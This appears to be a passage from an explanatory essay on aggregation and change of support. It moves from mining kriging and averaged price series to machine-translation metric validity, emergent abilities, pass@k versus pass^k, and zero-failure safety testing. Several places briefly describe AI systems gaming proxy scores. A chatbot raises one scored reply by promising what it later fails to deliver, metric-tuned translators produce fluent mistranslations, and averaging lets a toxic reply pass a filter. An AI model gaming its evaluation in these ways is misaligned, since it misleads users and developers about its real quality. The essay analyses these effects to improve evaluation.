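$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z(s), Z(B)) = \frac{1 + 24 \times 0.3}{25} = 0.328$$

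Dividing by the variance of cores, which is 1, gives a slope of 0.328. If a core is 2 above the mean, the best prediction for its block is 0.66. The prediction has a standard error of 0.47, so the block has about a 23 percent chance of passing the cut-off of 1, even though its core is twice the cut-off.

Suppose the company drills one core in each block and mines every block whose core passes. It picks 15.9 percent of the blocks. Their cores average 1.53 above the mean, but the blocks themselves average only 0.50 above it. About 15 percent of the chosen blocks are truly above the cut-off, and the company leaves behind about 39 percent of all the blocks that are. These errors arise even when every core is read correctly, because many of the high cores come from spots that happen to be richer than their surroundings.

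Drilling more cores per block can make the overstatement worse if the company ranks blocks by their best core. In a typical block, with a true grade of 0, the best of four cores is expected to be well above 0. Over the whole deposit, the best of four averages 0.86 above the mean, and the best of all 25 pieces would average 1.64 above it. The blocks still average 0, so these figures come entirely from picking the highest of several numbers.

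Inferring from blocks to cores, by contrast, requires no shrinkage towards the mean, because the pieces of a block with a known grade of 1 average exactly 1. But their grades have a standard deviation of 0.82 around that average, so about half of the pieces are below the cut-off that the block just meets, and about 11 percent are poorer than the deposit as a whole. This spread would matter a great deal to anyone who had to rely on a particular piece, though not to a mill that crushes the whole block.

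### Block kriging

A company usually has many cores, some inside the block and others at various distances around it. Block kriging combines them into a prediction of the block's average grade. The prediction starts at the deposit's mean $\mu$ and moves up or down according to how far each core is from that mean:

$$\hat{Z}(B) = \mu + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(Z(s_i) - \mu)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ come from a set of equations, one for each core $i$:

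$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, C(s_i, s_k) = C(s_i, B)$$

The right side is the covariance between core $i$ and the block, which is the average of the core's covariances with all the points in the block. A core in the middle of the block therefore tends to get more weight than one far outside it. The left side contains the covariances among the cores, which prevent double counting. Two cores drilled side by side are nearly duplicates, so together they get little more weight than one would alone. *Spatial change-of-support and misalignment problems* (Craigmile, 2014) gives this weighted sum as the best linear predictor, meaning that no other weighted sum of the cores has a smaller expected squared error.

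With one core, the equation gives the slope of 0.328 found above. With four cores from the same block, each weight must satisfy $\lambda(1 + 3 \times 0.3) = 0.328$, so each is 0.173 and they sum to 0.69. If the four cores average 2 above the mean, the block is predicted to be 1.38 above it, and the standard error of the prediction falls from 0.47 to 0.32.

These predictions are the right numbers to compare with the cut-off when choosing blocks. With one core per block, the prediction exceeds 1 only if the core exceeds 3.05, so the company should set its cut-off for cores at about three times its cut-off for blocks. But counting the predictions that pass is a poor way to estimate how many profitable blocks the deposit contains:

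| Quantity compared with the cut-off | Standard deviation | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single cores | 1 | 15.9% |
| True block grades | 0.573 | 4.0% |
| Predictions from four cores per block | 0.476 | 1.8% |
| Predictions from one core per block | 0.328 | 0.1% |

Core grades vary more than block grades, and kriged predictions vary less because they omit variation that can't be inferred from the cores. Replacing raw core grades with kriged predictions therefore turns a large overcount of the blocks above a cut-off into an undercount. Estimating the share of blocks above the cut-off requires modeling the whole distribution of block grades, and Gotway Crawford and Young point to nonlinear kriging methods that geostatisticians developed for this purpose.

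Common forms of kriging also depend on the assumptions that the mean is constant or follows a known pattern, and that the covariance between two points depends only on the distance and direction between them. If the two halves of a deposit have different geological histories, a covariance estimated from both may be wrong for each. The engineer also has to estimate the covariance from the available cores and then treat the estimate as exact. Gotway Crawford and Young warn that the stated error of a prediction may therefore be too small.

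When the mean is unknown, the usual version of kriging requires the weights to add up to 1. A single core would then get a weight of 1, and the predicted grade of the block would be the grade of the core. A geologist can shrink a lucky reading towards the mean only if they know roughly what the mean is from other cores.

Most practical methods in geostatistics use data on small units to estimate values for large ones. Estimating small-unit values from large-unit data is harder, because many different sets of small-unit values have the same average. Craigmile advises building the statistical model at the finest scale possible and then aggregating, though he notes that data at that scale may not exist. When a company has measurements on several supports, such as cores and the average grades of blocks it has already mined, it can combine them with kriging, as Goovaerts (2019) explains in *Kriging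 Interpolation*.

### Weekly averages and false momentum

A measurement has a support in time as well, such as a second, a day or a month. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints a day until a Thursday, when the number jumps to 107 and stays there. If the company's weeks start on Monday, the weekly averages are 100, then 104, then 107. A chart of these averages shows the single jump as two rises in a row, and a manager who sees the first might correctly predict the second.

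In *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (1960), the economist Holbrook Working calculated the size of this effect for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock. Although daily changes in a random walk are uncorrelated, changes between the averages of successive periods are correlated. For example, a shock in the middle of a week shifts that week's average by only part of the shock's size, and the next week's average by the full amount.

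Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, write the change between two monthly averages as a weighted sum of the daily shocks in both months. The weights rise through the first month and fall through the second, so every shock after the first day of a month enters two successive changes. For averages of $n$ daily values, adding up the products of these weights gives a correlation between successive changes of

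$$\frac{n^2 - 1}{2(2n^2 + 1)}$$

This is 0 for $n = 1$, when there is no averaging, 0.17 for $n = 2$ and 0.24 for a seven-day week. It approaches 0.25 as $n$ grows. On a dashboard of weekly averages, a rise of 10 is therefore followed on average by a further rise of 2.4, even if the daily movements are unpredictable.

The momentum is easy to misread because it is real for the averages. Next week's average will probably be higher, but only because the daily level has already risen. A trader can't profit from this, since they would have to buy at today's price, not last week's average. A manager who responds to the second rise as if it were new information is responding twice to the same event.

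Benmoussa and colleagues show that this has distorted research on oil prices. Forecasters commonly test a model against a no-change forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. In studies of the real price of oil, the last value was usually a monthly average. If daily prices follow a random walk, the best forecast of next month's average is the last daily price. With 21 trading days in a month, using that price instead of the last monthly average should in theory reduce the mean squared error of a one-month forecast by 46 percent. In the actual data, the reduction was 40 percent. The theoretical advantage shrinks to 12 percent at three months and 1 percent at two years, because the gain comes only from knowing the starting price.

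Several models for predicting oil prices beat the old no-change forecast. Against the last daily price, only forecasts based on futures prices still did significantly better, and only at long horizons. For comparison, studies that recommend combining several forecasts often report improvements of 12 percent or less. Much of the models' apparent skill came from comparing them with a forecast that discarded information already known by the end of the month.

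The simplest remedy is to use the last value in each period instead of the average. Watkins, in *The Effect of Averaging Variables Which Are the Cumulative Sum*, recommends this, or any other fixed point in the period, and notes that an average weights shocks unevenly. In an annual average of monthly values, a shock in January has twelve times the weight of a shock in December. If only averages are available, Rosenberg (1971), in *Statistical Analysis of Price Series Obscured by Averaging Measures*, shows that the false correlation is understood well enough that many hypotheses can still be tested, and that a simple transformation can remove part of it.

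Closing values are not always better, because the argument for them assumes that shocks last. If a daily figure is random noise around a fixed level, its last value predicts next week less well than the weekly average does. Successive changes in the weekly average then have a correlation of −0.5, since an unusually high week tends to precede a more ordinary one. Many real measures mix lasting shocks with noise, so anyone looking for a trend should check the daily data to see which dominates before choosing what to chart.

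### Scores and thresholds for AI systems

The variance calculation applies to any whole made of correlated pieces, so it works for conversations and replies as well as for blocks and cores. Suppose a developer tests each of 100 versions of a chatbot on a single reply. Let a version's true quality be its average over 25 replies, with the same variance and correlation as in the mining example. The best of the 100 replies scores about 2.51 above the mean, but the version that produced it is on average only 0.82 above. With 1,000 versions, these figures rise to 3.24 and 1.06. The larger search finds a better chatbot, but the developer's overestimate grows from 1.69 to 2.18. Scoring the winning version only on new replies removes this bias.

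Cut-offs are just as sensitive to the unit. Suppose a developer has a filter that flags any reply with a toxicity score above 1, and then decides to apply the same cut-off to the average score of a 25-reply conversation. In the example, the share flagged falls from 15.9 percent to 4.0 percent with no change in the chatbot. Lowering the cut-off to 0.57 restores the share but not the protection. A conversation with one reply at 6 and the others at 0 averages 0.24 and passes easily. (An alarm that goes off when any single action passes has a different problem, because longer runs produce more alarms.)

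The mean suits a mine because a block with twice the average grade yields twice the metal, wherever in the block the metal is. Gotway Crawford and Young caution that, even in geography, an average over a region does not describe every quantity of interest. The mean is often wrong for text, where one false step can ruin a proof and a warning is useless if it comes after the dangerous instruction.

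A more basic difference is that drilling a spot does not change the relation between that spot and its block, which the slope of 0.328 describes. Training a chatbot on scores for single replies can change the corresponding relation between a reply and its conversation. Suppose training raises the score of one reply in each conversation by 2 and leaves the other 24 unchanged. The old slope predicts that the conversation's average quality will rise by 0.66, but it rises by only 2/25, or 0.08. The average can even fall if the chatbot improves the scored reply in a way that makes the others worse, for instance by promising something it later fails to deliver.

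A slope estimated before training therefore can't show whether training worked. Mining companies can compare their predictions with the metal the mill recovers. Similarly, a chatbot's developer can score a fresh random sample of whole conversations after each round of training.

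## Machine-translation metrics for systems and for sentences

Machine-translation researchers use automatic metrics, programs that score translations, as proxies for human raters. Every year since 2007, they have compared these metrics with human ratings in a contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The comparison covers both systems and segments. A system is a whole translation program, and a segment is one piece of text that it translates. Segments were single sentences until 2024 and have been longer passages since. Most metrics score segments, and a system's score is the mean of its segment scores over a test set.

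Developers use the same machine-translation metrics to decide which of two systems to release and to pick the best of several translations of a sentence. A metric can rank systems well but rank translations of a single sentence badly, or the reverse.

### Agreement in the 2025 contest

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 metrics with human ratings. For systems they used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly the data favour one system over the other. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second number. With $M$ pairs,

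$$\mathrm{SPA} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i<j}\left|p^{\text{human}}_{ij} - p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\right|$$

Guessing gives about 0.5. For segments, the organisers took two translations of the same segment and counted how often the metric and the human rater agreed on which was better or that they tied. Two metric scores count as tied if they differ by less than a margin that the organisers tune for each metric.

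These are averages over 14 language pairs:

| Metric | How it scores a translation | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to a human translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with a human translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with a human translation | 0.770 | 0.543 |
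| MetricX-25 | Neural network trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Neural network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The two columns use different statistics, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. The segment scores can be compared with random guessing. WMT includes a control metric that sees only the source text and so gives every translation of a segment the same score. It is right only when the human rater scored both translations equally, so its result of 0.193 is the share of ties. Picking a winner at random would be right for half of the remaining pairs, or about 40 percent of all pairs. YiSi-1, the best metric on segments, reached 56 percent.

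Claude 4 was among the best metrics on systems but did worse than random picks on segments. A likely reason is that a language model asked for a score out of 100 often gives both translations the same round number. Those ties matter little in an average over hundreds of segments, but they are useless for choosing between two translations.

In earlier contests, too, metrics correlated better with human ratings of systems than of single sentences. In 2019, metrics that used a human translation generally had correlations above 0.8 for systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the best metric had a correlation of 0.349 on Japanese–English sentences from 2023 when comparing translations of the same sentence.

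### Why systems are easier to rank

Averaging a metric's scores over many sentences reduces errors that vary from one sentence to the next. Suppose system A translates every sentence 2 points better than system B, and the metric's error in comparing two translations has a standard deviation of 20 points. On one sentence, A's translation gets the higher score 54 percent of the time. Over 400 sentences, the error in the average difference shrinks to $20/\sqrt{400}$, or 1 point, and A gets the higher average score 98 percent of the time.

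An error that is the same in every segment doesn't cancel when scores are averaged. If the metric also gives B 3 extra points for its style, A's chance of outscoring B on a single sentence falls only from 54 to 48 percent, but its chance over 400 sentences falls from 98 to 16 percent. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) argues that errors of this kind explain why a metric can correlate well with human ratings of segments and still rank systems wrongly. Robinson's identity similarly allows the correlations for persons and for states to differ in sign.

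The 2025 results suggest that averaging often makes a difference statistically significant before the difference is meaningful. Lavie and colleagues found that when two systems differ by 0.87 BLEU points, the BLEU difference has an 80 percent chance of being significant. The gap must reach 3.0 points for an 80 percent chance that the human ratings also differ significantly. For GPT-4.1, the two thresholds are 1.5 and 6.1 points. Noise in the human ratings accounts for some of the difference between the thresholds.

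A few very bad systems can also make system-level agreement look high. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 contest, which used Pearson's correlation. Among 22 English–German systems, two were far worse than the rest. Across all 22, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings, and YiSi-2, which compares a translation directly with the source text, had 0.92. Without the two outliers, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and YiSi-2's to −0.01. YiSi-2 separated the two worst systems from the rest but apparently could not rank the others.

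Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. YiSi-2's correlation for English–Russian was −0.77 because it gave one poor system a very high score. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13. Correlations are also unreliable when computed on a small set of similar systems. BLEU's correlation was about 1 for the German–English systems ranked second to fifth and about −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two sets have three systems in common.

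Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before computing the correlation. Their rule for identifying outliers uses the median because outliers distort the mean and standard deviation. WMT later switched to pairwise measures, which limit an outlier's influence. One outlier among 22 systems affects only 21 of the 231 pairs, however bad it is.

A perfect system-level correlation may be weak evidence that a metric is reliable when few systems are compared. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, reports that most metrics ranked the systems exactly as humans did and interprets this as a sign of reliability. But the correlations it reports for translation are all 1, 0.33 or −0.33, which fits a comparison of only three systems. A random ranking of three systems would match the human ranking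 one time in six.

### Which translations to compare

A segment-level correlation depends on how researchers group the scores. They can pool all translations of all sentences, group different systems' translations of the same sentence, or group one system's translations of different sentences. The last two methods compute a correlation within each group and then average the correlations.

Suppose three systems each translate an easy sentence and a hard one. Human raters give the easy translations 92, 90 and 88, and the hard ones 60, 50 and 40. A metric based only on the source text gives every translation of the easy sentence 90 and every translation of the hard one 50. Its pooled correlation with the human ratings across all six translations is 0.96, and it correctly scores each system's translation of the hard sentence lower. But it gives all translations of the same sentence the same score,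 so it can't help choose between them.

Grouping changes the results of real metrics as well. For Japanese–English in 2023, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* reports these correlations, with each metric's rank in brackets:

| Metric | Same sentence | Same system | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.349 (1) | 0.411 (1) | 0.474 (1) |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.342 (2) | 0.351 (10) | 0.410 (12) |
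| KG-BERTScore | 0.327 (6) | 0.390 (2) | 0.455 (2) |
| MetricX-23-c | 0.311 (12) | 0.265 (25) | 0.342 (22) |

Someone who chose by the pooled figures would prefer KG-BERTScore to XCOMET-Ensemble, although XCOMET-Ensemble is slightly better at comparing translations of the same sentence.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested the groupings with "sentinel" metrics, which deliberately lack information needed for a proper evaluation. One sentinel takes only the source as input, and another takes only the translation. If a sentinel ranks well, the test rewards something other than judging translations. They found that pooling and grouping by system can both have this flaw, and recommended comparing translations of the same sentence, which WMT now does. They also raised the concern that leading metrics may rely on spurious correlations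 in their training data. For example, a network trained on human ratings could learn that long sentences tend to get low scores, and pooling would reward it for that.

Grouping by sentence removes the advantage a metric gets from estimating the source's difficulty, but not the advantage it gets from recognizing good text. In the 2025 contest, the sentinel that scores only the translation, and so cannot check it against the original, got 0.494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489. Ties may explain part of GPT-4.1's low score, but a fluent mistranslation would be an obvious way to get an undeserved high score from a metric like the sentinel.

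The right grouping depends on the use. A translation agency that wants to find the worst passages in one system's output, so that a human can correct them, is comparing different passages, and the difficulty of each source is useful information. For choosing between candidate translations, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes correlating the score differences between translations of the same source. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of their shared difficulty and keeps the size of the gap, which a count of correct winners ignores.

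### Choosing and rewarding single translations

Many developers now generate several candidate translations of each sentence and keep the one that a metric scores highest. They can roughly estimate how much this helps from the metric's correlation with human ratings among translations of the same sentence. If the metric's scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 candidates scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With CometKiwi-XXL's within-sentence correlation of 0.349, the expected gain in human rating is $0.349 \times 1.77$, or 0.62 standard deviations. A developer who used the pooled correlation of 0.474 instead would expect a gain of 0.84.

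The real gain could be smaller than 0.62, because WMT's correlations come from the outputs of many different systems. Sixteen candidates from one model are usually more alike, and so harder to rank. However, noise in the human ratings lowers the measured correlation, so the correlation with actual quality is probably higher than 0.349.

Some developers go further and use a metric as a reward in training. The 2025 contest included systems tuned in this way, and Lavie and colleagues recomputed the system-level results without them, keeping mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services:

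| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel that scores only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Metrics that developers commonly optimise agreed better with human ratings when the tuned systems were excluded, while agreement hardly changed for metrics they rarely optimise, as one would expect if tuning raised the metric more than it raised human ratings. This isn't a controlled experiment, since the excluded systems may differ from the others in more than their training. But the sentinel's agreement improved more than any other metric's, which suggests that tuning favoured text that looks like a good translation whether or not it matches the source.

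The organisers of the main translation contest expected a problem of this sort. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that automatic rankings may favour systems that use a metric to pick among candidates, and said that the human ranking would replace theirs. They also compared the metrics with one another on about 14,000 passages per language pair. Scores from XCOMET and from a prompted GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.44 for Czech–German and −0.01 for English–Bhojpuri. Two metrics that are unrelated to each other can't both be close to human judgement, so for Bhojpuri at least one of them would be a poor selector. (The organisers ranked systems for that language with a version of chrF instead.)

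Metrics that rank systems well can also miss very bad individual translations. In the 2025 contest, some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that a human had rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86 percent and Claude 4 scored 73 percent. TASER-No-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's o3 model and was as good as Claude 4 at ranking systems, scored 23 percent. For Russian, the second human scored only 13 percent, so some of these judgements are hard for anyone.

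Training on a metric can still produce better translations. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model with a learned metric in place of human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. A metric with modest validity on segments can improve a model for a while, but it is risky to measure progress by the rise in that metric.

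### Newer metrics

Defenders of learned metrics can argue that these problems are limited to BLEU and other metrics of its generation. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) gave good evidence for this view in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, using the subtitle to tell researchers to stop using BLEU because neural metrics were better and more robust. More recently, Tan and Monz (2025) built ReMedy, a metric that learns from pairs of translations instead of single ratings. It achieved the best results to date for both systems and segments on data from the 2022 to 2024 WMT contests.

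The 2025 contest makes it hard to conclude that the gap has closed. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which was trained on human ratings, took the top three places for scoring segments, ahead of COMET-22 and MetricX-25. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest possible causes, including harder and longer source texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages. Tuned translation systems explain part of the result. Excluding them reduces COMET-22's deficit to chrF at the system level from 0.080 to 0.016, but this comparison does not cover segments.

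Going back to chrF for choosing translations would be a mistake because chrF, like YiSi-1, needs a human translation of the same text, and anyone who had one would not need to choose. Among metrics that work without a human translation, GEMBA-v2, which prompts a small version of GPT-4.1, had the best segment-level result in the main comparison, at 0.533. This is better than the 0.4 for random picks but still far from reliable.

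The best evidence for the defence is TASER-Ref, which prompts o3 with a human translation to compare against. It scored 0.846 on systems and 0.549 on segments, close to the top on both. A metric can therefore be valid at both levels, but validity at one doesn't imply validity at the other, and claims about new metrics often cover only one. In *CompactQE*, for example, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues use system-level correlations to argue that small open models can replace large proprietary ones. Those correlations support using the small models to compare systems.

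A more promising change is to have the metric compare candidate translations directly, since the task is to choose between them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have language models compare candidates for the same source two at a time, then keep the one that wins the most comparisons. In offline tests on the 2025 benchmark, this was clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and keeping the one with the highest score. Direct comparison also avoids the problem of two candidates receiving the same round score.

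### Validation at the unit of use

To validate a metric for choosing translations, a developer would have to test it on the kind of choice it will be used for. The candidates should come from the developer's own model, and the metric should have only the inputs that will be available in use, which usually means no human translation. Human raters, without knowing which is which, would then compare the chosen translation with the one the model would have produced without selection. The result applies only to the number of candidates tested, because the metric's errors are more likely to affect which translation is chosen when there are more candidates.

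A metric used in training needs repeated testing, because each round of training changes the translations it scores. Using a different metric for the final evaluation helps, and Lavie and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. But a second metric doesn't replace human ratings, because metrics can make the same mistakes. Mathur and colleagues compared five metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems and found that more than half of each metric's mistakes were shared by all five. Test results also depend on which systems are included. According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), this is partly why WMT's own validation favours metrics that track accuracy of meaning over those that track fluency.

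WMT (2026) moved the human ratings for its 2026 contest closer to this kind of choice. Raters see three translations of the same passage together, with the surrounding document, although the translations still come from different systems. A new task tests whether metrics can identify passages with no errors, which a publisher needs to know before skipping human review. Participants must fix their score threshold in advance. In the 2025 test on disastrous translations, the organisers picked the best threshold for each metric afterwards, which a publisher could not do.

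## Test scores per token, per attempt and per deployment

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a user usually needs the whole answer, and a company that deploys the model may handle millions of conversations. An ability or a hazard can look very different at each of these scales. Often the larger unit succeeds only if every part does, so the aggregation rule is the minimum. If each of $n$ parts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole succeeds with probability $p^n$. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.90 therefore gets 35 percent of ten-token answers entirely right, while a model with probability 0.99 gets 90 percent.

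### Jumps in ability

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities appeared abruptly as language models grew. Small models scored near zero on tasks such as four-digit addition, while a larger model did well. This raised safety concerns because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Benchmarks often used exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises smoothly with size, exact match stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply:

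| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers entirely right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplication and addition problems with answers of four or five digits. Accuracy measured by exact match jumped sharply as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that would have to change, performance improved steadily with size. Small test sets made the jump look sharper because they can miss low but nonzero accuracy. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 91 percent of the time. With more questions, even the smallest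 models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92 percent of the claimed jumps there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the model rates the correct option highest.

The formula $p^n$ assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. If 10 percent of the tokens in a set of ten-token answers are wrong, the share of answers that are entirely right can range from zero, when each answer contains one error, to 90 percent, when all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers. At 99 percent accuracy per token, the range is only 90 to 99 percent. Accuracy per token is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on whole answers until it is close to 1.

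Averaging over tokens can also hide a single hard one. If nine tokens are certain to be right and the tenth has a 10 percent chance, the average is 0.91, and $0.91^{10}$ gives a 39 percent chance that the whole answer is right, when the actual chance is 10 percent. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the correct figure, even if the tokens aren't independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the tokens before it, which is how language models compute them.

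Some jumps remain under smoother measures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found three BIG-Bench tasks with a jump under every metric tried, including metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, scores began to improve only when the loss fell below a threshold, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct option.

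*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models that learn addition from different random starting points. It scored each model by its loss on the worst token of an answer, a continuous measure that would reveal the single hard token in the example above. The models' scores still fell into two clusters.

The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find jumps is open to criticism too. It divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5, too low to count as a jump, despite the rise from 20 to 90 percent.

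A phone number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, so for a user the jump in fully correct answers is real whatever its cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task. For tasks like this, exact match is the right measure of usefulness, and accuracy per token can help predict when it will rise. A developer who sees per-token accuracy rise from 0.80 to 0.90 has reason to expect many more fully correct answers soon, at least on tasks where smooth per-token gains explain the jump.

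### One success or every success

AI agents give different results when they repeat a task, so developers often test each task several times. One common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Another, written pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With a fixed success rate $p$ and independent attempts, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

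If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success per attempt, at least one of eight attempts is almost certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends the first measure for tools where one success is enough, and the second for agents that customers expect to work every time.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which can make a weak system look strong. A die shows a six on 17 percent of rolls, but ten rolls include at least one six 84 percent of the time. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects to the measure's popularity for agents in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026). It suits a programmer who can test ten versions of some code and keep one that passes, but not an agent that issues refunds, because nobody can simply discard an attempt that has paid the wrong customer.

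Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the final state of the company's database after each attempt. These are results for five of the 18 models they tested, with 20 attempts per task:

| Model | Average attempt | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with 20 successes |
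|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 attempts on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. If all tasks were equally hard for GPT-6 Astra and its attempts were independent, it would succeed 20 times on about 0.002 percent of tasks and almost never fail 20 times. Repeated attempts at one task share that task's difficulty, so for most tasks a second attempt by GPT-6 Astra adds little information.

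The formula $p^k$ therefore applies to each task separately. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the success rates across tasks before raising to the power $k$ gives too low a figure. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at retail tasks in τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark that introduced the all-$k$ measure. It succeeded on all eight attempts for 25 percent of the tasks, whereas raising 0.61 to the eighth power would give 2 percent.

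(The same inequality affects estimates for a single task. An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts has an observed rate of 0.9, and $0.9^8$ is 43 percent. But among all the ways to choose eight of those 20 attempts, only 35 percent contain no failure, and this second figure is the unbiased estimate. Li and colleagues use the first method, because the second gives zero to every task with fewer than $k$ successes. Their all-20 figure for Kimi-K3 is 17.6 percent instead of 13.4.)

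Whether consistency helps customers depends on whether they repeat the same task. If a customer runs eight different tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, the chance that all eight succeed is slightly over 1 percent with either GPT-6 Astra or Kimi-K3, because only the average success rate matters. A customer who runs the same task every day is much better off with GPT-6 Astra, provided that model can do the task. A company can also learn which tasks GPT-6 Astra always fails and give them to staff, whereas Kimi-K3's failures are harder to predict.

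Kimi-K3 would be the better choice if a company could try each task repeatedly on a copy of its database and recognise a success. Recognising a success is difficult without the benchmark's hidden checks. In 67 percent of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed the database, finished normally and received no error message from its last tool.

Other recent tests also find large gaps between occasional and consistent success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work with several stages. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54 percent at least once in three attempts and 31 percent all three times. On another group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task all three times.

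Dependence between attempts also makes a model's average less precise. Each model in the study by Li and colleagues made 10,140 attempts. If these were independent, the standard error of GPT-6 Astra's average would be 0.5 percentage points. Because attempts at the same task resemble each other, the actual standard error is 2.0 points, about what 600 independent attempts would give.

### What a clean test can rule out

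Developers want to know how often a model will fail after release, even when there are no failures in a safety test. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

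If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, this shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations would pass this test 97 percent of the time, and would then fail about 100 times in ten million conversations. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs 300,000 trials without a failure.

These trials must also be independent. If a developer runs 300 prompts ten times each, and failure depends entirely on the prompt, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper limit is 1 percent.

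After release, the expected number of failures is 100 whether or not conversations are independent, but dependence can make the total vary more. If conversations are independent, the total will almost certainly be close to 100. If failures come in bursts of 100, perhaps because a program keeps sending the same prompt, there is a 37 percent chance of no failures and a 26 percent chance of 200 or more.

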